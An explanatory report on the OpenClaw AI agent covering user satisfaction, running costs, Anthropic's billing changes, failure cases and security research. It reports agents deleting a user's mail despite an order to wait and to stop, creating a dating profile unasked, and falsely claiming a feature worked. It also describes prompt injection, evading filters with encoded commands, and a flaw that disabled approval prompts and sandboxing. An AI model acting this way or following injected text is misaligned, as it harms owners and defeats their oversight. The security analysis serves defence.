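The lowest figures in the table partly follow from the definitions. Ma and colleagues define risk exposure as harm that a post reports or clearly expects, so nearly every post in that row will be a complaint. Most of these posts described access the writer had granted rather than damage the writer had suffered, and owners whose files stayed safe had little reason to post. The 10.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that OpenClaw endangered nine users in ten. The cost figure is more informative, because people also post to recommend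 cheap setups.

Nor is the 56.3 percent a retention rate. A user who left OpenClaw for something better could count as having a concern met.

The labels are also less reliable for rare categories. Six people checked 400 posts and agreed with GPT-5 mini's choice of consequence 96 percent of the time. But they saw the model's label before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely, and Ma and colleagues had used the same posts to write the coding rules. The model's macro-F1 for consequences, a score that weights every category equally and where 1 is perfect, was only 0.60. Risk exposure accounts for about 2 percent of the posts that reported a consequence, so its figure is among the less reliable ones.

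The data also come from one website during the agent's first months of fame, and an angry owner who posted thirty times is counted thirty times. Some of the praise may be advertising. Two of the excerpts that Ma and colleagues present as typical refer to a product by the same odd name, "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)". One writer credits it with cutting a weekly chore from 8 hours to 45 minutes, and the other turned to it after failing to install OpenClaw three times. If these excerpts are advertisements, the filter probably missed others too.

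None of this casts doubt on the broad pattern. A few mislabelled posts could not close the gap between 67.7 percent for results and 34.7 percent for cost, and both figures are based on thousands of posts.

### What users said they intended to do

A March 2026 survey of 436 people who had used OpenClaw seems more encouraging. In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026), their intention to keep using it averaged 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 5. Distrust averaged 2.94, just below the midpoint.

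Du's model assumes that beliefs about a product produce feelings, and that feelings produce an intention. In the model, beliefs about how useful, intelligent and personal OpenClaw is shape a general attitude towards it. Worries about privacy, risk and not understanding how it works produce distrust. Du estimated all the links together with structural equation modelling, which fits several regressions at once. Each link has a standardized coefficient, which is the change in one quantity, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the other.

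| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Better than the alternatives → attitude | 0.32 |
| Seems intelligent → attitude | 0.27 |
| Fits my needs → attitude | 0.21 |
| Seems risky → distrust | 0.28 |
| Privacy worries → distrust | 0.24 |
| Hard to understand → distrust | 0.19 |
| Attitude → intention | 0.49 |
| Distrust → intention | −0.22 |

Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the effect of a belief on intention. The effect is about 0.16 (0.32 × 0.49) for the belief that OpenClaw is better than the alternatives, and about −0.06 (0.28 × −0.22) for perceived risk. If the model is right, believing the agent is useful affects intention about two and a half times as much as believing it is dangerous. That would fit with people installing OpenClaw after Steinberger told them not to.

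Du asked all the questions at once, so the model can't establish the direction of cause and effect. People who have already decided to keep a program may talk themselves into liking it. The questions also overlap. Someone who agrees that "using OpenClaw is a good idea" is unlikely to deny intending to use it, so some of the 0.49 comes from asking nearly the same thing twice.

Stated intention is weaker evidence than continued use because respondents could tick "agree" without paying a bill or repairing a broken installation. Du recruited them through a survey platform and online AI communities, where people who had given up on OpenClaw were less likely to see the link. Of the respondents, 42 percent were students and 59 percent had a postgraduate degree. Many had owned an agent for only weeks when they answered in March, at the height of the craze, and use fell that spring.

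### The work that lasted

Laboratory studies can't show whether people would still be using an agent months later. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), for example, gave students five tasks to do with OpenClaw in 25 to 30 minutes, on a study machine stocked with invented tuition statements and internship offers. A session like that can measure how far people trust an agent when they first use it.

The Reddit accounts are a better guide here, though they are anecdotes. One user had OpenClaw build a script that pays for parking at the times when the user used to get tickets. Another had it offer guest articles to other websites, under the single rule that "nothing sends without a human". A third ran one agent for the whole immediate family. Someone who had helped others repair their installations said the ones that last belong to people who can explain what the agent does "in one sentence".

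These jobs recur, and the owner can easily tell if one has gone wrong, for example by getting a parking ticket.

But the parking job also shows how an agent can make itself unnecessary. Once the agent has written the script, a timer can run it without a language model, so the owner pays for no tokens. The same is true of the November invoices if every supplier sends the same kind of email each month. The model is worth paying for when it writes the script, and again when a supplier changes its layout and the script stops working. Otherwise, an owner who has the agent work out the job again each time pays repeatedly for the same reasoning.

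Some users found they already had something as good. One who used n8n, a tool for linking apps into fixed workflows, decided that what OpenClaw added "just wasn't worth it", given the time it took. Another kept a small local model only for direct questions and answers, which a chatbot can handle without access to files. Any chatbot that can search the web can also compare refrigerators for a small apartment, one of the example tasks from Jin and colleagues. Their more ambitious version of message handling, in which the agent schedules meetings and sends follow-ups, does need an agent with access to accounts, but they offer it as an illustration, not as something they observed people doing.

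OpenClaw is therefore useful, but for a narrower range of work than its admirers claimed in January. It suits recurring tasks that vary too much for a fixed script, need access to the owner's accounts, and are quick to check.

Owners first had to get OpenClaw working. In the Reddit study, accounts about who could use the agent at all had the lowest satisfaction rate of any group, 42.8 percent. Nearly half of these accounts concerned installing it or connecting it to a model. One person who had finished setting it up called it "still annoying as hell to setup". Those who succeeded tended to credit a guide or a hosting company more than OpenClaw. Version 2.0 later made setup easier, but everyone in the study had installed an earlier version.

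### What a month costs

The cost of running OpenClaw could be hard to predict. Chatbot subscribers pay a flat fee, but OpenClaw users with an API key pay for every token the model reads and writes, and the model reads far more text than they type.

OpenClaw sends the model a long system prompt even when the user types only "hello." *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Mac computers, recorded a prompt of over 33,000 characters in a fresh installation, including a list of 53 skills and seven files about the agent and its owner. OpenSkyNet's *Token Use and Costs*, a copy of OpenClaw's own documentation, puts English text at about four characters per token, so the prompt alone is around 8,250 tokens. Tool definitions add more, so 10,000 tokens is a reasonable estimate for the first call.

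In the earlier example of a 20-call task, each call adds 1,000 tokens and the model reads 390,000 in all. If it also writes 500 tokens per call, it writes 10,000 in total.

New OpenClaw installations that use Anthropic's models start with Claude Opus 5.5, according to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists that model at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, the task would cost $1.76, with $1.56 for reading and $0.20 for writing.

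Caching brings this down a good deal. Anthropic can store text it has just processed and charge less to read it again. Storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.20. If the 20 calls follow one another quickly, the model processes only 29,000 tokens for the first time and rereads the other 361,000:

- 29,000 stored tokens at $5 per million: $0.145
- 361,000 reread tokens at $0.20 per million: $0.072
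- 10,000 written tokens at $20 per million: $0.20

That is about 42 cents. Three such tasks a day come to $37.55 over a 30-day month.

The agent also runs a scheduled check every half hour, or 1,440 a month. The five-minute cache always expires before the next check, so each one costs $0.05 to process 10,000 tokens from scratch, plus $0.002 for a 100-token reply. The checks cost $74.88 a month, twice as much as the tasks, even if none of them finds anything.

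The next table repeats the calculation for four Claude models. The last column assumes the checks run inside a conversation that has grown to 100,000 tokens.

| Model | 90 tasks | 1,440 checks | Month's total | Checks in a 100,000-token conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $68.60 | $149.76 | $218.36 | $1,445.76 |
| Opus 5.5 | $37.55 | $74.88 | $112.43 | $722.88 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $18.77 | $37.44 | $56.21 | $361.44 |
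| Haiku 5.5 | $1.10 | $1.87 | $2.97 | $18.07 |

The last column is realistic. One Reddit user had set an alert at 40,000 tokens and scheduled sessions to shorten the conversation, but OpenClaw still sent more than 100,000 tokens with the message "test". Opus 5.5 has a limit of a million tokens, so a conversation can become very expensive long before OpenClaw summarizes it.

The estimates leave out the reasoning that Opus 5.5 always does before it answers, which adds to the text it writes, and the further calls needed when a check finds something. Both raise the cost, but an owner can lower it by limiting the checks to waking hours or running them on Haiku. With Opus for the tasks and Haiku for the checks, the month costs $39.42. Most of the excess cost comes from settings that a new owner doesn't know about.

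That may be why so many users complained that the cost surprised them and so few complained about the price itself. According to OpenClaw's *Token use*, the command `/usage full` adds cost details to every reply, but the owner has to know to type it, and showing the cost doesn't stop the spending. Ma and colleagues recommend a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed. Prepaid credit works in much the same way.

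The highest reported costs deserve some suspicion. A personal blog, *Who is OpenClaw for?*, repeats "chatter" about setups that cost $500 to $2,000 a day. At 50 cents for each uncached call in a 100,000-token conversation, $500 would pay for about 1,000 calls a day. A runaway loop or a large group of agents could make that many calls, but a household assistant could not. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe a simple query that used millions of tokens and cost as much as several hundred dollars. Even at $15 per million input tokens, Anthropic's price for the old Claude Opus 4, $300 pays for 20 million tokens, so either the query was extraordinary or one of the figures is wrong.

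### Anthropic's subscription restriction

Many owners avoided these bills by running OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which started at $20 a month. Anthropic ended this option on April 4, 2026, with less than a day's public notice. After that, customers who used Claude with OpenClaw had to pay by the token, either through the API or as "extra usage" on top of their plan. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth one month's fee.

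The Next Web (2026) wrote that thousands of users faced increases of up to 50 times, which would be $1,000 a month for someone on the $20 plan. The owner in the example above would have gone from $20 to about $112 at today's prices, or to about $760 (38 times the subscription) with checks running in a bloated conversation. A 50-fold increase is therefore believable for a heavy user but much too high for a typical one.

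In Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was putting its own products first. Caching offers a technical argument for this. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reports that Anthropic designs its own tools to reuse cached text as much as possible. A timer that fires every 30 minutes is close to the worst case, because at Anthropic's prices uncached text costs 25 times as much as cached text.

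Users reasonably replied that their plans already had usage limits, and that an agent stopped when it reached them. One wrote that anyone who pays for a certain number of tokens should be able to use them by "whatever appropriate means". The disagreement is over what a subscription sells. If it sells a quantity of computing, customers should be free to use it through any program. But if the price assumes that most subscribers will use little, as with a gym membership, it is too low for a program that runs 48 times a day. Steinberger, by then an employee of Anthropic's main competitor, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

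The ban was strict only briefly. By April 21, when Clawdbytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026) appeared, Anthropic's staff had told the OpenClaw project that owners could again use their subscriptions through Claude Code. OpenClaw starts the owner's own copy of Claude Code, which handles the login, and passes the work through it. OpenClaw's *OAuth* still cites that assurance as the basis for the arrangement.

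In May Anthropic announced that from June 15 subscribers would instead get a separate monthly credit for such use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan, with usage charged at API prices. A $20 credit would have covered less than a fifth of the $112 month. Anthropic shelved the plan just before it was due to take effect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026). Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that such use still counts against the ordinary subscription limits, and an update of October 7 left that unchanged.

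Users can run OpenClaw on a Claude subscription today, but they have had to keep up with four changes to Anthropic's policy on whether this is allowed. OpenClaw's documentation warns that Anthropic can change the rules again at any time, and recommends an API key for anyone who needs predictable costs.

Among users who posted, more adapted than quit. Some moved to local models, and one found that GitHub's $40 Copilot plan gave more Claude use than $100 spent on Claude team accounts. The Reddit study pools posts from before and after April 4, so it can't show how much of the anger about cost came from the ban.

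The timing complicates Steinberger's claim that Anthropic caused the spring decline. Downloads reached their low in May, weeks after Anthropic had relented. The fall in OpenRouter's token counts also needs another explanation, because subscription traffic went directly to Anthropic and was never included in those counts. The ban could still have done lasting harm, since owners who switched tools on April 5 probably wouldn't have kept checking OpenClaw's documentation to see whether Anthropic had changed its mind.

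### When the agent failed

When an agent goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model's judgment, the harness that carried out the action, or the access and instructions the owner gave it. Most documented cases involve more than one of these.

The best-known case of an agent losing an instruction happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. As she told it on X in February 2026, she asked her agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to summarize the conversation, and the summary lost her instruction to wait. The agent started deleting mail and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to her Mac mini to shut it down.

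The harness failed first, because it dropped the one instruction that mattered when it summarized the conversation. But an approval setting would have survived the summary, and Yue called her own part a rookie mistake. The model was also partly at fault for moving from suggesting deletions to making them. If someone who studies this professionally can make such a mistake, the default settings require too much of everyone else.

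Forgetting is usually less dramatic than that, as with the owners who had to keep re-explaining their circumstances. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which compares OpenClaw with a competing assistant called Fo, notes that OpenClaw as installed has no list for tracking the user's open tasks. A better model can't fully make up for that, so the problem lies mostly in the harness.

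**False success.** One user found that when a model returned nothing, OpenClaw passed the request to the next model on its backup list without showing an error, so the owner unknowingly got an answer from a weaker model. This fallback is a design choice in the harness, though the owner or a default setting put the weaker model on the list. Another user's agent reported that a feature worked when it had never tested it. That error came from the model, and the only remedy the user found was a standing instruction to verify claims before making them.

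**Updates broke some working setups.** One owner, who had stopped updating after losing several hours each time, wrote that "every new version critically broke something". This is the clearest case of failure in the harness, because neither the model nor the owner's instructions had changed. With about three stable releases a week, if one release in twenty broke a given setup, its owner would face a repair roughly every seven weeks. Users also caused some of the breakage themselves, and another user admitted to breaking agents almost daily by changing their configuration without testing it first.

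Owners who refuse updates are left with the known security holes in old versions. Zheng and colleagues sensibly advise owners to back up their configuration, read the list of changes and test before updating, which is the work of a system administrator.

**Deleted mail and files.** Zheng and colleagues describe two further deletions. In one, a user asks OpenClaw to organize and archive old email, and it classes much of the mail as expired and deletes it. In the other, a user asks it to back up a database and clear out expired logs, and it deletes normal logs too. They present both as observed failures but give no users' names or dates, so the cases are weaker evidence than Yue's account.

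The model is more clearly at fault in the first case, where it misread a request to archive, which means to keep. The second user did ask for a deletion, but the model got the criteria wrong, a mistake a human assistant might also have made if nobody had said what counted as expired. In both cases, the harness ran the commands without asking, as it does by default, and the owners had given the agent a login that could delete. Giving the agent read-only access to the mail account, or making a backup before the job, would have reduced the harm to an inconvenience.

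In February 2026 the news agency AFP reported that a computer science student's OpenClaw agent had made him a dating profile and was screening candidates, though he had not explicitly told it to. He had set up the agent to see what it could do and connected it to sites for AI agents such as Moltbook. He later discovered the profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for matches on their owners' behalf, and said it did not represent him well.

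The student had given the agent an open-ended brief, and his settings let it create accounts without asking, so its joining a new site for agents wasn't a malfunction in the ordinary sense. But a person with any social sense would know that a request to explore some software doesn't include looking for a girlfriend for the person who asked, and the model didn't make that distinction. The harness, OpenClaw, couldn't make it either, because it handles a dating site sign-up as a series of web requests like any other. A rule that the agent must ask before opening any account in its owner's name would have stopped it. The site could also have stopped it by asking the student to confirm that he wanted a profile, which would have protected the people his agent was assessing as well.

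## The security risks of letting an agent run code

OpenClaw has deleted owners' mail and files by mistake. An attacker can misuse the same access without breaking into the computer in the usual sense, sometimes just by sending the owner an email.

OpenClaw is dangerous because it reads text from strangers while holding private data and passwords, and it can also send messages and run code. The text includes emails, web pages and shared documents. Willison has called much the same combination the "lethal trifecta". A program that reads strangers' mail but can't send anything or run code can't leak the private data it holds. OpenClaw can do both unless its owner restricts it, and those restrictions make it a less useful assistant.

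### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text placed in an email, web page or file so that the model treats it as an instruction from its user. For example, one of the November invoices could contain an instruction to forward recent bank statements to another address. When the model opens the invoice to find a total, it may well ignore the instruction. If it follows the instruction, OpenClaw carries out the resulting tool call like any other.

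Rekt News, a site about cryptocurrency thefts, describes a researcher who used an email to extract a user's private key in five minutes. Aikido's *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous* mentions attacks that started when an agent read a Google Doc, even though the owner clicked nothing.

Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. But a language model receives the owner's request, the agent's standing instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and has to work out from context which parts to follow. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw marks text from the web and other outside sources as untrusted before passing it to the model, but hostile text can still influence the model, according to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*.

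Filters that look for suspicious text can miss injected instructions, because these can read like ordinary requests. An attacker could write "Send the statements to our new accountant," just as the owner might. Attackers can also disguise the wording to get past a filter. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, describe a keyword blacklist in KimiClaw, Moonshot's version of OpenClaw, that blocks messages naming certain sensitive files. When they gave OpenClaw forbidden commands in encoded form, the model decoded them and planned to carry them out.

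An attacker can get past even a very good filter with enough attempts. If the filter stops 99 of every 100 malicious messages, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 200 has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The attack still fails unless the model follows that message's instructions, but OpenClaw is free, so the attacker can test messages on a private copy first.

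In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 200 skills that their scanners had flagged as possibly flawed. They ran the skills with a live agent and planted instructions in the outside content that the agent processed. The agent ran the planted code in 48.5 percent of cases.

In almost all of those cases, the agent copied text from the outside content into a command, and the shell ran part of that text as a separate command before the skill had even started. The planted code reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5 percent of the cases. The sample is not typical of all skills, but attacks through the shell don't require a flaw in the skill, so other skills that take text from the agent may be no safer. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend that agents stop passing such text through a shell. That would prevent these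 attacks, though a model could still follow the stranger's instructions.

### Exposed gateways

An attacker who can send commands directly to the gateway doesn't need to fool the model. The gateway should accept commands only from its owner, but some owners ran theirs on a public internet address, often on a rented server. Anyone can find such a gateway by scanning the internet, and may be able to control it if it has no password or an unpatched flaw.

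Counts of exposed gateways in early 2026 ranged from hundreds to more than 135,000. Rekt News reports that researchers found hundreds of instances without authentication around the time of the January name dispute. Censys counted over 21,000 on January 31, and CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* (2026) gave more than 30,000 on February 16. HackerNoobTips' *Is OpenClaw Really a Dumpster Fire* reports a SecurityScorecard scan that found 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses. Datawhale, a Chinese learning community, reports more than 135,000 for February.

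Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. Rekt News described gateways with no login, while a scan may include any gateway that responds like OpenClaw, even if it requires a password. One address can also host several instances, and SecurityScorecard found an average of 1.4 per address.

Datawhale attributes the largest figure to a joint scan by the security company Bitdefender, the news site The Register and the software company Admin By Request, which would be an unusual collaboration. The figure may instead come from SecurityScorecard's live dashboard, whose mid-March counts for China and the United States alone total 133,900. A running total can also count an agent twice if its server changes address, which is less likely in a single scan.

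A reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of gateways were reachable in February. Of the gateways it found, SecurityScorecard classed 63 percent as vulnerable and 12,812, or about 32 percent, as open to attackers running code on them. These figures don't show how many owners were attacked.

The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253 (its number in a public catalogue of software flaws), also affected people whom the scans would have missed. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. A malicious web page could make OpenClaw's control page send the owner's access token to an attacker, who could then turn off approval prompts, move commands out of the sandbox and run code on the host machine. Owners who had turned on both protections were therefore hardly any safer.

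Admin By Request explains that the flaw affected even gateways that accepted connections only from the owner's computer. The attacker's page could connect through the owner's browser, which was already on that computer, so neither this restriction nor a home router blocked the attack.

OpenClaw's developers released a fix on January 29, less than a day after the first report, but it didn't protect owners who had stopped updating because new versions broke their setups. More flaws followed. OSV's *CVE-2026-59261* (2026), published in July, describes one with a severity of 8.4 that let settings files in a project folder override the owner's credentials for a model provider.

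### Malicious and careless skills

A skill consists largely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so installing one gives a stranger's text more authority than an email has, since an email shouldn't contain instructions for the agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the lack of a boundary between data and instructions as one of the format's basic weaknesses. Another is that a single approval can give a skill lasting permission. In December 2025, researchers demonstrated this with a skill that ran real ransomware after the user had approved it once.

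In early February 2026, the security company Koi carried out the first audit of ClawHub. It checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, or about 12 percent, were malicious. CoClaw reports that 335 malicious packages came from a single campaign, which became known as ClawHavoc.

Antiy CERT, the incident-response team of a Chinese security company, later counted 1,184 malicious skills that attackers had uploaded disguised as legitimate ones, according to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills.

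These totals measure different things. Snyk counted confirmed payloads, which is a stricter test than linking a skill to a known campaign. Antiy's total may include skills that ClawHub had already removed. The registry was also growing quickly and held 48,682 skills by March, so dividing Antiy's total by the 2,857 skills in the first audit, which gives 41 percent, is not a reliable way to estimate the malicious share.

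Hundreds of malicious skills can come from a few attackers. Guo, Jia and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites, and two accounts had published 81 percent of them. Most belonged to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The attackers usually said that the skill needed another program, often one whose name sounded like part of OpenClaw, and got the agent to install it.

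The threat continued after the early scandal. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, and collected login keys from programmers' computers and automated build servers. They don't link the campaign to ClawHub. The number of victims was probably much lower than 1.7 million, since one build server can install the same package many times.

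Skills written without malicious intent can also contain security flaws. The study by Li, Guo and colleagues, published in November 2026, covers all 48,682 skills in ClawHub's March snapshot but excludes malicious ones. Software scanned the registry for possible flaws, and the researchers reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand.

| What they examined | How common the flaw was | What happened when they checked whether an agent could reach it |
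|---|---|---|
| Outside software that skills depend on | 49.6% of skills with dependencies they could identify used a version with a known flaw | Agent input reached the flawed function in 3.0% of the affected skills |
| Code written by the skill's author | 315 skills let agent input reach a place where it could run as code | They exploited 21 of 22 in a sandbox |
| Passwords and keys printed in a skill's output | 22 confirmed leaks | Printed text goes to the model, where a later injection could expose it |

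The 49.6 percent figure mostly reflects flaws that an agent would never trigger. The 315 skills matter much more, though they make up less than 1 percent of the registry. That count is somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers agreed less often on this kind of flaw than on the others (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### What an attacker gains

A compromised agent has whatever access its owner gave it. If it runs under the owner's normal computer account, it can read the owner's documents, saved passwords and private keys, and use any website where the browser is logged in. Its emails come from the owner's address, so colleagues have little reason to doubt them. The mail server would also accept a thief's script that used the invoice script's login.

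OpenClaw's memory and scheduled jobs can also prolong an attack. If an injected instruction gets into MEMORY.md, OpenClaw adds it to later prompts, and a new scheduled job can repeat the harm every night. Deleting the email that carried the instruction removes neither the memory entry nor the job.

An agent can do more damage on an office computer because one employee's login may open a customer database or the company's source code. In *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, Perry (2026) was still warning about this in November but also called the program very useful, and its access explains both the risk and the usefulness.

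### How often attacks worked in tests

Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five Chinese products based on it. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories, modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The cases range from gathering information about a target to stealing data and destroying files. The table shows how many succeeded in five of the categories and overall, with the number of cases in brackets.

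| Agent | Reconnaissance (14) | Discovery on the machine (29) | Stealing credentials (14) | Moving to other machines (12) | Sending data out (15) | All (205) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 (20%) |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 50 (24%) |
| KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 14 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 84 (41%) |
| QClaw, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 113 (55%) |
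| AutoClaw, GLM-4.6V | 13 | 22 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 102 (50%) |
| ArkClaw | 7 | 22 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 61 (30%) |
| MaxClaw | 7 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33 (16%) |

Every agent was weakest in the early stages of an attack, when the attacker is gathering information about the system. Administrators routinely run commands that list a computer's network connections or user accounts, but the same commands are useful to attackers, and a model that sees only the command can't distinguish between the two.

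The harness also made a large difference. OpenClaw and KimiClaw both ran on Kimi K2.5, yet KimiClaw completed 8 of the 12 attempts to reach other machines and OpenClaw completed 1. Changing the model inside OpenClaw made less difference. The Kimi version disclosed credentials in 4 of 14 cases and the GPT version in none, but with so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

These percentages overstate the danger in one respect, because some of the "successful attacks" were harmless. In one, AutoClaw printed "test" followed by a number, four times. Others only created a hidden folder or listed the current user's permissions. The test also doesn't measure the main danger, which is how often a malicious email would give an attacker control of the agent's instructions. Most cases seem to have given the agent a harmful instruction directly, so they only show what it will do once an attacker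 has that control.

Wang, Gao and colleagues also regroup the results from the same 13 categories by the stage of the agent's operation, such as receiving input or running tools. Against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time at the input stage and 7 percent at the stage that returns results. One of the regrouped figures is wrong. They report a 20 percent rate for QClaw's tool-execution stage and call it QClaw's only effective defence, but the successful attacks in the categories assigned to that stage add up to 47 of 84, or 56 percent.

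The models tested are now old. OpenClaw's default Anthropic model is now Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than Claude Sonnet 4, and version 2.0 has changed the harness too. Current models may well refuse more of the blatant requests, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to them. The weakness in the early stages is more likely to persist, because better judgment doesn't help much when the same command can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it.

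### Defences and their gaps

Approval prompts let a person block a harmful command, but only if that person understands what the command does. Prompt injection makes this harder, because a model that has accepted a false instruction may treat the harmful step as part of its task and describe it that way. Approval fatigue adds to the risk, since people who see many prompts may start approving them without checking.

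Permission checks in the harness work even when nobody is paying attention. claw-stack, a third-party guide, contrasts them with AGENTS.md, a file of written rules that the model is expected to follow. An injected instruction might override a rule in that file such as "never use the browser", but if the owner blocks the browser tool in OpenClaw's settings, the gateway refuses any call the model makes to it. Flaws in the code can still defeat these checks. CVE-2026-25253 let attackers change the settings, and Wang, Gao and colleagues got OpenClaw to read files outside its permitted folder by using links that pointed to them.

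With a container, the operating system enforces the limits on what an agent's code can do. OpenClaw's container is strict, but the owner has to turn it on. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the container has no network access, cannot change its own system files, runs without administrator rights and gets 1 GB of memory. By default, it also has no access to the agent's normal working folder. NanoClaw, a smaller rival, is designed around containers.

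Even so, a container can't protect what the owner passes into it, such as the mailbox password for the invoice job. OpenClaw's gateway also stays on the host, so an attacker who exploits a flaw there bypasses the container.

Running the agent on a separate machine with separate accounts is the most dependable protection, because an attacker can't steal data the agent doesn't have. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* says OpenClaw should be run only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. This is good security advice, but it rules out most of what people want a personal assistant to do.

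As a compromise, the owner can remove one of the three dangerous ingredients for each job. For the invoices, the owner could create a mail account that receives only invoices, give the agent a read-only login, and let it connect only to the mail server. An injected instruction could still make the agent put a false amount in the spreadsheet, but the agent would have little data worth stealing and few ways to send it anywhere. Few owners will do this for every task, and an agent that handles all of a person's messages can't work under such limits.

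Scanning skills before installation catches known attacks better than new ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues tested 12 detection tools on 4,000 harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones, most of which they had generated and confirmed in a sandbox. The strongest tool built for skills caught 98.4 percent of attacks hidden in code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions. A harmful instruction can read like a useful one, so a scanner has to check whether it makes sense for that skill.

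Good results on real malicious skills can also mislead. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, ranked first on skills collected from the wild but near the bottom on the full benchmark. Most of the wild samples came from one campaign, so recognizing that campaign was enough to score well. One of the general-purpose tools raised false alarms on 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills, which makes it useless as a filter.

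### What version 2.0 changed

*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) presents the August 30 release mainly as an effort to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app. The release also contained hundreds of security changes, several of which address weaknesses described above.

An approval is now tied to the session and person that received it, as well as to the exact command and script. Owners can see and revoke the standing approvals of scheduled jobs, and can set each conversation to read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. When someone installs an outside plugin, OpenClaw shows the permissions it would receive, and prompts the user again if an update would add more. This review doesn't establish that the plugin's code is safe.

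A new Secret Store can keep a password out of the model's input and insert it only into a request to an approved website. An injected instruction can't make the model repeat a password that was never in its input. But the store doesn't encrypt its contents on disk, and the protection covers only some encrypted web requests from commands that the gateway runs, and doesn't extend to containers. It also wouldn't help the invoice script, which connects to a mail server instead of a website. The owner would have to let the script read the password, and the script could then print it or send it elsewhere.

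The defaults changed much less. The sandbox is still off unless the owner turns it on, and separate containers for work on other machines and special roles for guests are also optional. Existing conversations without one of the new access settings keep their old permissions after the upgrade. Version 2.0 therefore gives careful owners better tools, but its simpler setup also makes it easier to start with broad access without thinking about the risks.

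### Whether security fears limited demand

OpenClaw drew many security warnings. Palo Alto Networks published *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) on January 29, and two weeks later Goldman (2026) reported security experts' concerns in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*. According to CoClaw, the Dutch data protection authority advised against using the program on systems with sensitive data. By February 19, security fears had led Meta and other AI companies to restrict its use, according to an earlier story linked in Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). Chinese state agencies and banks followed in March.

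Growth continued after these warnings appeared, which suggests that fear was not the main limit on adoption. The project had over 85,000 stars when Palo Alto Networks published its warning, and it passed 250,000 in early March. Stars measure attention, but downloads also kept rising into March and set their record in June. Use did fall in the spring, but that was weeks after the most prominent warnings and closer to the time of Anthropic's subscription ban.

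Users also wrote far more often about other problems, such as cost. In the Reddit study by Ma and colleagues, about 16 percent of the consequences people reported involved cost, while about 2 percent involved exposure to risk. In Du's survey, people's intentions were linked less strongly to perceived risk than to their belief that OpenClaw was better than the alternatives.

However, both studies looked mostly at people who had already tried the program. Someone who read about stolen passwords and decided not to install it wouldn't appear in Du's sample, and probably wouldn't post about it on Reddit. The evidence suggests that fear drove away few existing users, but it can't show how many people were too afraid to start.

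Company bans are the clearest case of security limiting use, because they can stop employees who want OpenClaw from using it. They are weaker evidence of whether people wanted it. A breach harms the employer, which therefore has good reason to forbid software even if its staff find it useful, and a ban suggests that some employees were installing it or might. Meta's own behavior was mixed, since Zuckerberg had spent a week trying OpenClaw and the company bought Moltbook less than three weeks after the restrictions made news.

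Some people understood the risks and kept using their agents anyway. Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* quotes a user whose agent could log into a bank, and who admitted that "in theory, clawdbot could drain my bank account". The user compared the agent to a human assistant, who might misuse a credit card, have a computer stolen or fall for an impostor. In this user's view, using the agent meant trading those risks for a completely different set, including prompt injection.

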